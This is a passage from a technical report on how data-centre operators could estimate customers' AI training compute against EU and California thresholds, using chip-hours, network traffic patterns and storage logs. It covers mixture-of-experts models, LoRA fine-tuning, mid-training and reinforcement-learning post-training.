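Using all 405 billion parameters would give a result about ten times too high. The hardware method doesn't need this correction, because the chips run only the active experts. But an analyst who took the compute from the hardware method and assumed the model was dense would get the wrong token count, 1.7 million tokens per step.

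Expert parallelism also complicates the estimate of total parameters. Suppose 385 billion of the 405 billion parameters are in experts and 20 billion are in shared parts, and the developer uses the Llama layout but spreads the experts over each group of eight data-parallel positions. The job would then contain 128 copies of the shared parts but only 16 copies of each expert. At six bytes per parameter, each chip would send about 0.9 GB for the shared parts and 2.1 GB for its experts.

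Applying the formula to the combined 3.0 GB with d = 128 would give only about 65 billion parameters. To recover the full 405 billion, the analyst has to apply it to the two exchanges separately, using d = 128 for the shared parts and d = 16 for the experts. Flow records might make this possible, since each chip would belong to both a large gradient group and a smaller one.

Network traffic indicates only roughly how many parameters are active. All-to-all traffic increases with the number of experts that process each token, but also with the hidden size and the number of tokens. The hardware method is safer for estimating the compute of a suspected mixture-of-experts model.

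### Recomputation, precision and idle time

When a job recomputes intermediate results to save memory, it repeats the forward pass, so Li and colleagues use eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. The Commission's guidelines allow developers to leave the extra two out of the legal total.

Meta's 41% utilization figure also excludes recomputed operations, because it counts only the arithmetic that the model requires. For a job with full recomputation, an estimate based on everything the chip executed would be a third too high. Meta did not use full recomputation in Llama's main phase. If it had, the chips would have executed about 5.4 × 10^19 FLOP per step, of which the model required 4.1 × 10^19, and each step would have taken 8.3 seconds at the same arithmetic rate.

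Recomputation can show up in the flow records as extra all-to-all exchanges when the model is a mixture of experts, but in a dense model the extra exchanges usually stay inside the server.

Not knowing the precision of the arithmetic can cause a larger error. Erben and colleagues explain that halving the number of bits typically doubles a chip's peak rate, and the Commission counts all operations equally regardless of precision. If the Llama chips had used 8-bit arithmetic and still achieved 41% of the peak, they would have performed about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP in the 54 days, twice the actual figure. The gap can be wider on newer chips. Nvidia's 8-bit training peak for a Vera Rubin rack is more than four times its 16-bit peak.

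An operator who knows only how many chips a job used and for how long can't tell which precision it used. When a chip supports several precisions, Erben and colleagues recommend using its peak rate at the lowest one. This reduces the risk of missing a large run but can greatly overstate the compute of a job that mostly used 16-bit arithmetic.

The chips may also be idle for part of the rental. Applying the rate of 400 TFLOP/s to the full 54 days of the Llama run could overstate the compute by up to about 11%, because at least 90% of the time was productive. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for AI companies to disclose how they use their chips, counts spare machines, downtime and newly installed racks as idle compute. Its example disclosure puts idle compute at an illustrative 7%. An operator with flow records can count the training steps instead of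 guessing the idle time.

### Several runs under one account

Attributing all of a customer's chip-hours to one model would often overestimate that model's training compute, because the total may include many experiments, several models and an inference service. In Dean and Larsen's example, 64% of a company's compute goes to research and development that improves AI capabilities, which includes experiments and data preparation as well as training.

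Separating training jobs from inference jobs isn't enough, because the law excludes some training and counts some inference. The European Commission excludes failed experiments whose results the developer discards, but it includes earlier training of any weights that the developer builds into the model. It also counts the computation used to generate training data that the developer doesn't make public. A developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 has to count the computation for all 100.

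Meta used a similar process after pretraining. For each prompt, a version of Llama typically generated 10 to 30 answers, and a second model chose the best for fine-tuning. On the network, generating these answers would have looked like inference. An operator estimating training compute would therefore have had to count this work without also counting answers to ordinary users.

Dean and Larsen propose that companies keep a database recording each workload's chip type and chip-hours, and whether an inference job's output feeds into training. They would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. An operator can do this conversion from its own records, but only the customer is likely to know where the output went.

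Without such a database, the operator can still calculate an upper limit on the whole account's compute. If all of a customer's chip-hours could not have reached a threshold, the operator doesn't need to separate the jobs. The limit covers only work on that operator's chips, since the customer may have trained the same model elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar approach called compute accounting, in which a data centre documents what its chips did and then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a prohibited training run.

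### When the estimate straddles a threshold

The table converts the thresholds into H100-hours. Its 8-bit row assumes twice the 16-bit peak.

| Precision and utilization | H100-hours to reach 10^25 FLOP (EU) | H100-hours to reach 10^26 FLOP (California) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 20% | 14.0 million | 140 million |
| 16-bit, 40% | 7.0 million | 70 million |
| 16-bit, 60% | 4.7 million | 47 million |
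| 8-bit, 60% | 2.3 million | 23 million |

The 54 days of the Llama run amount to 21.2 million H100-hours. That is enough to exceed the EU threshold even at 20% utilization, but not enough to reach California's threshold even with 8-bit arithmetic at 60% utilization. An operator could draw both conclusions without knowing anything about the model.

If useful training took up 90% of the full run, 67 days of work would have required about 74 days, or 29 million H100-hours. The operator could rule out a total of 10^26 FLOP only by establishing that the job used 16-bit arithmetic, even though the actual total was 3.8 × 10^25, well below that threshold.

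If the operator knows the precision and assumes 40% utilization, the true compute should usually be between 0.5 and 1.5 times the estimate. These limits reflect a typical utilization range of 20 to 60%, so an unusually inefficient job could fall outside them. If 8-bit arithmetic is possible, the upper limit rises to three times the estimate. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the hardware and parameter methods usually agreed, and differed by no more than a factor of two even when researchers had to guess some inputs. Those researchers used published information about known models, which is generally easier than identifying a customer's job from traffic.

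| Threshold | Central estimates that straddle it, precision known | Central estimates that straddle it, 8-bit possible |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | 0.67 to 2 × 10^25 | 0.33 to 2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 FLOP (California) | 0.67 to 2 × 10^26 | 0.33 to 2 × 10^26 |

Important models may well fall within these ranges. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) states that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites a clarification that this count includes reinforcement learning. If a model used just under 10^26 FLOP, a slightly high estimate would wrongly place it above California's threshold.

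When an estimate straddles a threshold, asking the customer for the numerical precision and average utilization would narrow it more than further analysis of the gradients. Erben and colleagues think companies would usually regard utilization as less sensitive than the model's architecture or the size of its training data. For the Llama run, those two figures and the number of training steps would have narrowed the range from a factor of six to a few percent, if Meta reported them truthfully.

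## Telling fine-tuning from pretraining

The compute a job used also helps show whether the customer was pretraining a new model or fine-tuning an existing one. The traffic from a single step isn't enough to tell, because full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights, repeats the same training step as pretraining.

If Meta had fully fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B with the layout and batch size it used for pretraining, each chip would still have sent 12.6 to 18.8 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds. Developers often leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss in supervised fine-tuning, but the chips still process them, so *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a report on a 7-billion-parameter model, counts them in its totals.

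### A fine-tuning run beside the Llama run

Fine-tuning usually needs far less data. For a 70-billion-parameter model and 1 billion tokens, the 6ND rule gives

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^9) = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

On 64 H100s running at 400 TFLOP/s each, this takes

(4.2 × 10^20) / (64 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 16,400 seconds, or about 4.6 hours.

| | Fine-tuning example | Llama 3.1 405B pretraining |
|---|---|---|
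| Tokens | 1 billion | 15.6 trillion |
| Compute | 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Chips | 64 | 16,384 |
| Uninterrupted time | 4.6 hours | 67 days |
| Step time | 16.4 seconds, at 1 million tokens per step | 6.2 seconds |

The Llama run used about 90,000 times as much compute, so even an estimate off by a factor of ten would show which job used more. Step time would not help, because the smaller job has the longer step.

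Some fine-tuning jobs use more compute than this example. *Olmo Hybrid* describes fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 47.6 billion tokens with 64 chips. That took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, nearly five times as much as the example, although the model is a tenth of the size of the example's.

### What LoRA changes

LoRA adds the product of two much thinner matrices to each of the model's fixed weight matrices. For a fixed matrix with d_in columns and d_out rows, the two thinner matrices contain r × (d_in + d_out) numbers in total, where r is a small number called the rank. For an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix and a rank of 16, the job trains 262,144 numbers instead of 67 million. At the same rank, applying LoRA to every matrix in the layers of Llama 3.1 70B gives about 0.2 billion trainable parameters.

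Only the added matrices have gradients to combine, so the gradient traffic falls by a factor of

(70 × 10^9) / (0.2 × 10^9) = 350.

If the 64 chips hold eight copies of the model, with eight chips per copy, each chip sends about 30.6 GB of gradients per step in full fine-tuning and 88 MB with LoRA. At the full speed of one of Meta's network connections, the exchange takes 0.6 seconds in full fine-tuning and under two milliseconds with LoRA.

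An analyst who applied the earlier gradient formula to the LoRA job would conclude that the customer was training a model of 0.2 billion parameters. The compute per step can expose this mistake. LoRA needs about 67% as much compute as full fine-tuning, according to Hugging Face's software guide *LoRA Without Regret*. The backward pass skips the gradients of the fixed weights, which cuts the operations per parameter per token from six to about four. Each step would then take about 11 seconds and 2.8 × 10^17 FLOP. For a model of 0.2 billion parameters, that much compute would mean 233 million tokens per step, 14 times as many as in the Llama run.

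LoRA doesn't shrink tensor-parallel or pipeline traffic, so a job with balanced pipeline traffic but almost no gradient exchange between copies of the model may well be LoRA fine-tuning.

The factor of 350 assumes that each copy keeps all its weights on its own chips. Many jobs instead use full sharding, in which each chip stores only a slice of the weights and gathers the rest when needed. *FCDP* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for this method's traffic, with W as the size of all the weights. In each step, full fine-tuning sends about W between servers for the forward pass, W for the backward pass and W for the gradients. With LoRA, ordinary software still gathers the fixed weights twice, so the total falls only from 3W to slightly more than 2W.

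Park and colleagues measured LoRA traffic on two servers with eight chips each. With ordinary full sharding, the servers exchanged 213.73 GB in every step. When each server kept the fixed weights in its main memory, the total dropped to 0.16 GB. A software setting can thus change the traffic between servers in a LoRA job more than a thousandfold.

In principle, timing could separate fully sharded LoRA from full fine-tuning. With LoRA, the forward and backward passes send about the same amount of data. In full fine-tuning, the backward pass sends twice as much as the forward pass because it also combines gradients. However, a full fine-tuning job can save its weights after the forward pass and reuse them in the backward pass, so that both passes send equal amounts.

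Some LoRA jobs exchange no gradients between chips. *ALTO* (2026) describes a system that trains many sets of added matrices at once and keeps each set on a single chip. If the original model is too large for one chip, the chips still gather its weights from one another.

LoRA also needs fewer chips. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, the study behind the Hugging Face guide, estimates that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the model, while LoRA takes only slightly more than running it. In a benchmark, Konishi and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with LoRA in 28 minutes on one eight-chip server and in 4.8 minutes on eight servers.

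Clear signs of LoRA are good evidence against pretraining. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but learned less efficiently once the data exceeded what the added matrices could store. A customer would therefore have little reason to use it to train on trillions of tokens.

### How large each stage is in practice

Developers now often put a stage called mid-training between pretraining and fine-tuning. It continues pretraining on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, sometimes with longer sequences. The table draws on four reports: *Olmo 3* (2025), about a 32-billion-parameter model; *EngGPT2* (2026); *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), an experiment with small models; and *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026).

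| Model and stage | Chips | Duration | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 512, then 1,024 | about 45 days | 977,000, calculated |
| Olmo 3, mid-training | two runs of 512 | 1.5 days | up to 37,000, calculated |
| Olmo 3, long sequences | 1,024 | about 1 day | up to 25,000, calculated |
| EngGPT2, pretraining | up to 512 | 23 days | 232,000, calculated |
| EngGPT2, mid-training | 64 | 7 days | 12,000 |
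| EngGPT2, long sequences | up to 512 | 20 hours | 2,000 |
| EngGPT2, fine-tuning and alignment | 16 to 64 | about 10 days | 4,000 |
| Persona model, 3 billion parameters, mid-training | 160 | 12 hours | 1,900 |
| Indic model, continued pretraining on 974 billion tokens | not given | not given | 25,147 |
| Indic model, supervised fine-tuning | not given | not given | 17,205 |

Chip count alone is a poor way to tell fine-tuning from pretraining, since Olmo 3's later stages used as many chips as its pretraining. Duration is a better measure, but Olmo 3's post-training still took about nine days, partly because the team ran each stage several times with different settings. Total compute is the most reliable of the three measures. EngGPT2's pretraining used about 150 times as much compute as its fine-tuning and alignment.

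An operator who assumed the same utilization in every stage would have underestimated the compute gap between pretraining and the final stages. EngGPT2 reached 21% utilization during pretraining but only about 8% in the final stages, so pretraining used only 58 times as many chip-hours, a smaller ratio than for compute. Assuming 40% utilization would have overstated the final stages' compute about fivefold, but the estimate would still have been too low to confuse them with pretraining.

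Token counts support the same ranking. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining for Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model, 150 billion of mid-training and 45 billion of post-training. For a second open model, the figures are 8 trillion, 3.2 trillion and 37.5 billion. Post-training used less than 1% as many tokens as pretraining in both cases, but mid-training used 2.5% as many for Olmo 3 and 40% as many for the second model.

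Reinforcement learning can use more chips than pretraining. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining on 6,144 chips in under four weeks, followed by four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips of the same type.

Few public records label both pretraining and fine-tuning jobs. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* labels both for the Seren cluster, though it bases the labels partly on job names. Pretraining jobs often used more than 100 chips, yet their median duration was within a factor of ten of that of other job types. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) labels full fine-tuning, LoRA and inference runs, mostly on four chips, but it records power instead of network traffic. Researchers therefore lack a good public test set for telling fine-tuning from pretraining.

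### Cases that size cannot settle

Continued pretraining trains a finished model on a large amount of new text, often from one field or language. Konishi and colleagues' cluster was sized to train a 70-billion-parameter model this way on about 300 billion tokens in four months. By the 6ND rule, this takes 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, 300 times as much as the fine-tuning example. An operator who looked only at size could easily mistake such a job for pretraining a new model.

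The boundary between continued pretraining and fine-tuning is unclear too. In the Indic model's records, supervised fine-tuning used about two-thirds as many chip-hours as the main stage of continued pretraining. The two jobs differ mainly in their data, which the operator can't see.

Pretraining a small model causes the opposite problem. *Revisiting the Shape Convention of Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports training a 3-billion-parameter model from scratch in about three days and an 8-billion-parameter model in about eight, each on eight Nvidia B200s. These jobs used fewer chips than the 70-billion-parameter fine-tuning example, and their chips could have exchanged gradients without using the switched network.

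A parameter search can make pretraining jobs smaller still. *LinMix* (2026) trained more than 7,000 tiny models from scratch to find a good mixture of training data. Each took between 0.2 and 2.6 chip-hours, less than the 3.8 chip-hours of Konishi and colleagues' LoRA run on one server. Together, they took about 6,600 chip-hours. A long series of similar short jobs suggests a search, but it doesn't show whether the customer is pretraining or fine-tuning, because developers also repeat fine-tuning with different settings.

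The storage log can help in all these cases because fine-tuning and continued pretraining have to begin by reading an existing model, while a new pretraining run has no weights to load. The table gives approximate sizes for a 70-billion-parameter model with two-byte weights and checkpoints of 14 bytes per trained parameter.

| Job | Model data read at the start | Data written at each checkpoint |
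|---|---|---|
| New pretraining run | none | 980 GB |
| Pretraining run after a restart | 980 GB | 980 GB |
| Full fine-tuning or continued pretraining | 140 GB | 980 GB |
| LoRA | 140 GB | 3 GB |

A job that reads 140 GB and then writes 980 GB at regular intervals has probably added optimizer state to an existing model. The ratio of writes to reads is more informative than either size alone, but it can be misleading if many servers read the same file, as they did at ByteDance. The log may not show the read if the customer downloaded the weights from the internet or had already stored them on the servers' own disks.

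Mid-training can look like a restart. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, mid-training resumed from a checkpoint saved before the end of pretraining. A developer continuing its own run this way can load the optimizer state along with the weights. An operator would then have to look for a change in the job's chip count, step time or sequence of checkpoints, and might find none.

### Where the law draws the line

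The law doesn't always require an operator to separate these stages. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the European Commission's guidelines treat any further training by or on behalf of the original provider as part of the same model. The compute from all of one company's training stages therefore counts toward a single total, as it does under California's law.

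A different rule applies when another company modifies the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that company becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. Its duties then cover only the modification, including the new training data. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below this threshold. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

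For full training of the same model, the number of parameters cancels out of the comparison:

6 × N × (new tokens) > 1/3 × 6 × N × (original tokens).

The modifier therefore crosses the line by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is 5.2 trillion tokens, or 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take 22 days on Meta's 16,384 chips. LoRA needs only about four operations per parameter per token, so a modifier using it could train on half as many tokens as the original run before crossing the line. If the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example had been pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, the fine-tuning job would fall short of the line by a factor of 5,000. Even a 300-billion-token run would reach only 6% of it.

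Some modifications use well over one-third of the original model's compute. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, a maker of coding tools, continued pretraining Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 on a large set of mostly code and then used reinforcement learning. A Cursor executive attributed about a quarter of the final model's compute to the original model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). If that figure follows the Commission's counting method, Cursor used about three times the original compute, or nine times the criterion. For the later Composer 2.5, handyai's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share at 85%, more than five times the original compute.

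An operator usually won't know the original model's compute. The law firm Freshfields notes that modifiers who can't find or estimate it can use a fallback threshold of one-third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk, and one-third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. The lower threshold, 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, is about 23,000 H100-hours at 400 TFLOP/s, or 64 chips for 15 days. It could serve as a first screen, because a smaller modification can't exceed one-third of the compute of any original model above 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's usual minimum for a general-purpose model.

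For larger jobs, the operator also needs to know who trained the original weights. If the storage log shows that an earlier job on the same account wrote them, the later job is probably further training by the original developer. If the weights came from outside, the customer may have downloaded another company's model or trained its own with a different provider.

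## Classifying reinforcement-learning post-training

Pretraining and fine-tuning both consist of training steps. Reinforcement-learning post-training also involves a great deal of inference, because the model generates the text it learns from. An operator who watched only the chips running that inference could mistake the job for a service answering users' requests.

### One cycle

The job repeats a cycle of five stages:

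1. Copies of the model, called generators, produce rollouts, which are attempts at a set of tasks.
2. A program or another model scores each rollout, for example by running tests on the code it contains.
3. The training chips run forward and backward passes on the rollouts and compute gradients that make high-scoring attempts more likely.
4. The optimizer updates the weights.
5. Weight synchronization copies the new weights to the generators.

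A rollout can be a single answer or a long exchange with an environment, such as an isolated computer on which the model edits and runs code. *ROLLART* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Alibaba and a Hong Kong university for long exchanges. Its software-engineering tasks take 30 to 50 turns each. In one test that trained an 8-billion-parameter model on such tasks with 32 Nvidia H800 chips, a cycle took 366 seconds on average. Generation took 54% of that time, training 23%, and starting the environments 15%.

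Cycles vary in length much more than pretraining steps do. When environments failed to start properly, the average cycle length rose to 513 seconds. In a production run on more than 3,000 chips, the longest response in each cycle was at least five times the average length, and the longest cycle took 1.5 hours. Whole cycles therefore lack the steady 6.2-second rhythm of the Llama 3.1 405B run, although the gradient exchanges within a training stage can still be regular.

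### Three layouts

What the operator sees depends on whether the same chips do both kinds of work.

| Layout | Expected pattern in flow records |
|---|---|
| Same chips alternate between generation and training | gradient exchanges in part of each cycle, with long gaps between them |
| Separate pools in lockstep | each pool is quiet while the other works, with a large transfer between them after each update |
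| Separate pools running asynchronously | both pools are active most of the time, with transfers between them that may not interrupt either |

When the same chips alternate between generation and training, the updated weights are already on the chips that will generate. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *SparseRL-Sync* that synchronization in this layout usually stays within a server. Some of it may still cross the network, because generation and training often work best with the model split differently, so the chips have to rearrange the weights when they switch.

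The main risk with this layout is observing the job only outside its training stage, when it would look like inference. In a 366-second cycle with a single 84-second training stage, a randomly chosen minute would miss that stage about 60% of the time. An operator needs records that cover at least one full cycle, and preferably several.

When separate pools run in lockstep, the generators wait for new weights before starting the next set of rollouts, and the trainers wait for those rollouts to finish. The pools' alternating idle periods should be easy to spot, but they waste time on expensive chips. Many newer systems therefore run both pools at the same time, even though some rollouts then come from slightly outdated weights.

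RollArt coordinates its asynchronous pools in six steps:

1. The system waits until it has collected enough scored rollouts for a training batch.
2. It tells the generators to stop accepting new requests, but keeps their unfinished rollouts.
3. The generators load the latest weights from the trainers.
4. Generation resumes.
5. The generators rebuild the KV caches of unfinished rollouts, because the old caches came from the old weights.
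6. While generation continues, the trainers compute gradients on the batch collected in the first step.

An operator would see generation pause during the second and third steps, then restart with a burst of prefill. If prefill and decode run on separate chips, which RollArt allows, many KV caches would cross the network soon after each update. Gradient exchanges would follow in the other pool.

*STALEFLOW* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes asynchronous systems in which each generator updates at its own pace, with no common pause. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (Chikhi, Zuin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which the trainers export a snapshot of the weights after every step and each generator finishes its current batch before loading it. In one run, rollouts were about 3.3 training steps out of date. Weight transfers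 in such a system would be spread over the cycle instead of arriving in one burst.

Scheduler records can help because the generation and training pools respond differently to failures. If a RollArt generator keeps failing, the system removes it and moves its unfinished rollouts to healthy generators. If a training worker fails, training restarts from the latest checkpoint. A customer may submit the pools as two jobs, and the log would then list what looks like a training run beside an inference service.

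### Weight synchronization

The most distinctive sign of reinforcement learning on separate pools is a recurring one-way transfer from chips that exchange gradients to chips that don't. Without compression, each generator copy receives data equal to the model's size.

Suppose a developer trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 64 H100s and generates rollouts on another 128. Each generator copy uses four chips, so there are 32 copies, two to a server. In 16-bit precision, one copy of the weights takes up

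(70 × 10^9) × 2 bytes = 140 GB,

and updating all the copies delivers

32 × 140 GB ≈ 4.5 TB.

The trainers' share of this traffic depends on the route. *When Shards Fly* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods. If the trainers send weights directly to every copy, all 4.5 TB leaves the training pool. If the generators pass the weights along a chain, the trainers send only 140 GB. In the method Xiao and colleagues propose, each piece enters a server once and then travels to the server's other chips over NVLink. With 16 generator servers, the switches would carry about 2.2 TB, with 140 GB coming from the trainers and 2.1 TB passing from one generator server to the next.

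The generators send much less data back to the trainers. If each cycle uses 4,096 rollouts of 8,000 tokens, the trainers receive about 33 million tokens. At eight bytes per token, which is enough for the token's identifier and the probability the generator gave it, that is 0.26 GB. Even with forwarding, the trainers send over 500 times as much data as they receive.

Gradient exchanges are larger but balanced. In the earlier fine-tuning example with the same model and 64 chips, each chip sent and received 30.6 GB per training step. An analyst can therefore look for a pool that has balanced exchanges and also sends a lot of data to a second pool.

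In reinforcement learning, every generator copy should receive the same amount of data after each update or every few updates, from chips that have just exchanged gradients. Ordinary inference also sends KV caches one way, but they vary in size and come from chips doing prefill. A new copy in an inference service loads the full weights only when it starts, and ByteDance's evaluation jobs typically loaded them only once every 1,000 training steps.

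A method designed for pretraining could misclassify this traffic. LLMPrism, for example, would combine the two pools into one job and label the links between them as pipeline or data-parallel.

The opposite error is possible when the weights pass through an intermediary. RollArt's trainers write the weights in blocks of about 1 GB to a store in ordinary servers' memory, and the generators fetch them from there. An analyst who looked only at traffic between AI chips would see what appeared to be two unrelated jobs. *AREAL-DTE* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can send updates through shared storage, in which case the evidence would be in the storage log. The trainers would write a new set of weights each cycle, and many generators would read it soon afterwards. Checkpoints have a different pattern, because a job normally reads them back only after a restart.

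### Why reported transfer times differ

Researchers disagree about whether weight synchronization takes long enough to matter. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, calls it negligible, reporting that 27 GB of weights took 0.019 seconds to transfer over NVLink, less than 0.2% of the step time. Xiao and colleagues cite a production system in which chips were stalled on weight transfers up to 27% of the time.

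| Source | Weights | Connection or method | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma | 27 GB | NVLink | 0.019 seconds |
| Verma | 27 GB | 30 GB per second, calculated | about 1 second |
| Xiao and colleagues | about 60 GB | optimized transfer between H20 chips | 0.335 seconds |
| Gao and colleagues | 61 GB | 400-gigabit InfiniBand | 9.4 seconds |
| Gao and colleagues | 61 GB | 200-gigabit Ethernet | 29.6 seconds |
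| Hu and colleagues, citing another system | roughly 1 TB | full weights | 740 seconds |

Verma's figure implies a rate of 1.4 TB per second, about three times the 450 GB per second that one H100 can send over NVLink, so the transfer may have used several chips at once. At 450 GB per second it would have taken 0.06 seconds, still far less than the rollout stage, which takes about 11.6 seconds. Verma also notes that the total savings were estimated by timing individual components, not by a complete run using both pools together.

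Model size and link speed explain much of the disagreement. In the 70-billion-parameter example, suppose generation takes 12 minutes per cycle. If each of the 64 trainers sends at 50 GB per second, updating all 32 copies directly takes 1.4 seconds, or 0.2% of the cycle. If the pools are in different clusters joined by one 200-gigabit link, the same transfer takes three minutes. If generation stops during the transfer, the cycle lengthens and the transfer takes up a fifth of it. Sending one copy across the slow link and forwarding it on the other side would cut the time on that link to under six seconds.

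Software also affects transfer time. Gao and colleagues' 61 GB transfer over Ethernet averaged about 2 GB per second on a link rated at 25 GB per second. Transferring a model a quarter of the size over InfiniBand still took 5.5 seconds, which suggests a large fixed overhead. Transfer time is therefore a poor guide to model size, and an analyst should count bytes instead.

A very fast transfer may also leave no flow record. If both pools fit inside one 72-chip rack, the weights can travel entirely over NVLink. The 192 chips in the example would need at least three such racks, but the developer could place some generators beside the trainers and let them forward the weights.

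### Sending only the weights that changed

Hu and colleagues found that most of the data in a full transfer is redundant. They compared the 16-bit weights of a 30-billion-parameter model before and after each update in five reinforcement-learning set-ups. On average, 0.6 to 0.7% of the values changed. At most 2% changed in each of four models with 8 to 671 billion parameters.

The optimizer changes almost every weight in its 32-bit copy, but most of the changes are too small to alter the weight once it is rounded to 16 bits. In BF16, the 16-bit format Hu and colleagues used, neighbouring values are roughly 0.4 to 0.8% apart, so a smaller change usually leaves the rounded value the same. Small changes can still add up in the 32-bit copy until the 16-bit value changes.

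SparseRL-Sync sends the position and new value of each changed weight, from which the generators can reconstruct the new weights exactly. If a position takes four bytes and a value two, and 0.61% of weights change, the transfer shrinks by a factor of

2 / (0.0061 × 6) ≈ 55.

Hu and colleagues report 32- to 54-fold reductions across their models, and about 60- to 101-fold with lossless compression. Synchronizing a model of roughly 1 TB took about one second. Peng and colleagues independently found that fewer than 2% of 16-bit weights changed in four workloads. Their compressed files for a 30-billion-parameter model were 2.5 to 2.9 GB, compared with 44.5 GB for a full checkpoint.

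In the 70-billion-parameter example, making updates 60 to 101 times smaller would cut each copy's update from 140 GB to 1.4 to 2.3 GB. An analyst who mistook this update for a full set of 16-bit weights would infer a model of about 1 billion parameters. With forwarding, the smaller updates would mean that the trainers send only five to nine times as much data as they receive in rollouts, instead of over 500 times as much.

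The size of the update also no longer stays constant. In Hu and colleagues' measurements, the share of changed weights fell from about 0.75% in the first steps to below 0.56% by the eighth. The share also depends on number format. It was 2.4% in FP16, which has finer steps than BF16, but only 0.07% in 8-bit precision. Skipping unchanged blocks of weights would save little, since about 95% of blocks contained at least one change.

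Compression does not hide who sends data to whom. Each update must still travel from the trainers to every generator, and a new generator still needs a full set of weights. But an operator who searches only for model-sized transfers would miss these jobs. Customers have little reason to avoid the method, because it loses no information. Hu and colleagues list Cursor's Composer 2 among the systems that already use sparse updates, at a scale of about 1 TB.

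### Why chip time and FLOP give different answers

Generation often takes most of the chip time but a minority of the arithmetic. At 2N FLOP to generate a token and 6N to train on it, the 33 million tokens in the example require

generation: 2 × (70 × 10^9) × (32.8 × 10^6) ≈ 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP

training: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (32.8 × 10^6) ≈ 13.8 × 10^18 FLOP.

Since decoding leaves the arithmetic units mostly idle, assume 5% utilization for generation and 40% for training. At the H100's peak of 989 TFLOP/s, the chip time is

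generation: (4.6 × 10^18) / (0.05 × 989 × 10^12) ≈ 93,000 chip-seconds

training: (13.8 × 10^18) / (0.40 × 989 × 10^12) ≈ 35,000 chip-seconds.

| | Generation | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of FLOP | 25% | 75% |
| Share of chip time | 73% | 27% |
| Time on the chips in the example | 12 minutes on 128 | 9 minutes on 64 |

If an operator assumed 40% utilization for all 192 chips over 12 minutes, the estimate would be 5.5 × 10^19 FLOP, three times the actual 1.8 × 10^19. Separating the pools before estimating compute would remove most of this error.

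The FLOP shares depend on the method. Many systems run an extra forward pass on the rollouts before computing gradients, to calculate the probability the current model assigns to each token. This adds 2N FLOP per token to training. Agентic workloads can increase generation's share if the generators repeatedly process a growing conversation without reusing the cache. Discarding rollouts can also increase it, because a discarded rollout uses generation FLOP but no training FLOP. If the developer in the example trained on only a quarter of the rollouts it generated, generation would account for 57% of the FLOP.

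In an extreme case, *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) trains a small model to suggest concepts that help a second, fixed model solve problems. To score eight sets of suggestions for one problem, the second model makes 1,024 attempts and a judge evaluates every one. A typical training step took 413 seconds, of which the attempts took about 300, judging 85 and the weight update 10. Nearly all of the computation is inference because the method trains on the suggestions, not the attempts.

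### Published figures

Few developers publish the FLOP they spend on reinforcement learning. They more often report time or numbers of chips, which can't be compared directly.

| Job | Measure | Generation | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RollArt test, 8 billion parameters | share of cycle time | 54% | 23% |
| RollArt production run | ratio of chips | 5 | 1 |
| Chikhi and colleagues, 32 chips | ratio of chips | 3 | 1 |
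| Chikhi and colleagues, 64 chips | ratio of chips | 1 | 1 |
| *Beyond Repeated Sampling* | share of step time | 94%, including judging | 2% |

Chikhi and colleagues' two ratios are for the same 30-billion-parameter model, so the split between pools depends on how the developer chose to use the available chips as well as on the task. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a training-to-inference compute ratio of about 1 to 4 in reinforcement learning and predicts that the inference share will grow. That ratio is more plausible as a measure of chip time than of FLOP, unless the developer discards most rollouts.

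Even the trainers' chip time can be misleading. In RollArt's production run, the training chips sat idle for up to 62% of a cycle while waiting for rollouts. The run trained a model with hundreds of billions of parameters for a coding product and lasted a week, for a total of roughly 500,000 chip-hours. If every chip had sustained 400 TFLOP/s, the run would have used about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, or 7% of the EU's threshold. The real figure was probably much lower, since most of the chips were generating rollouts.

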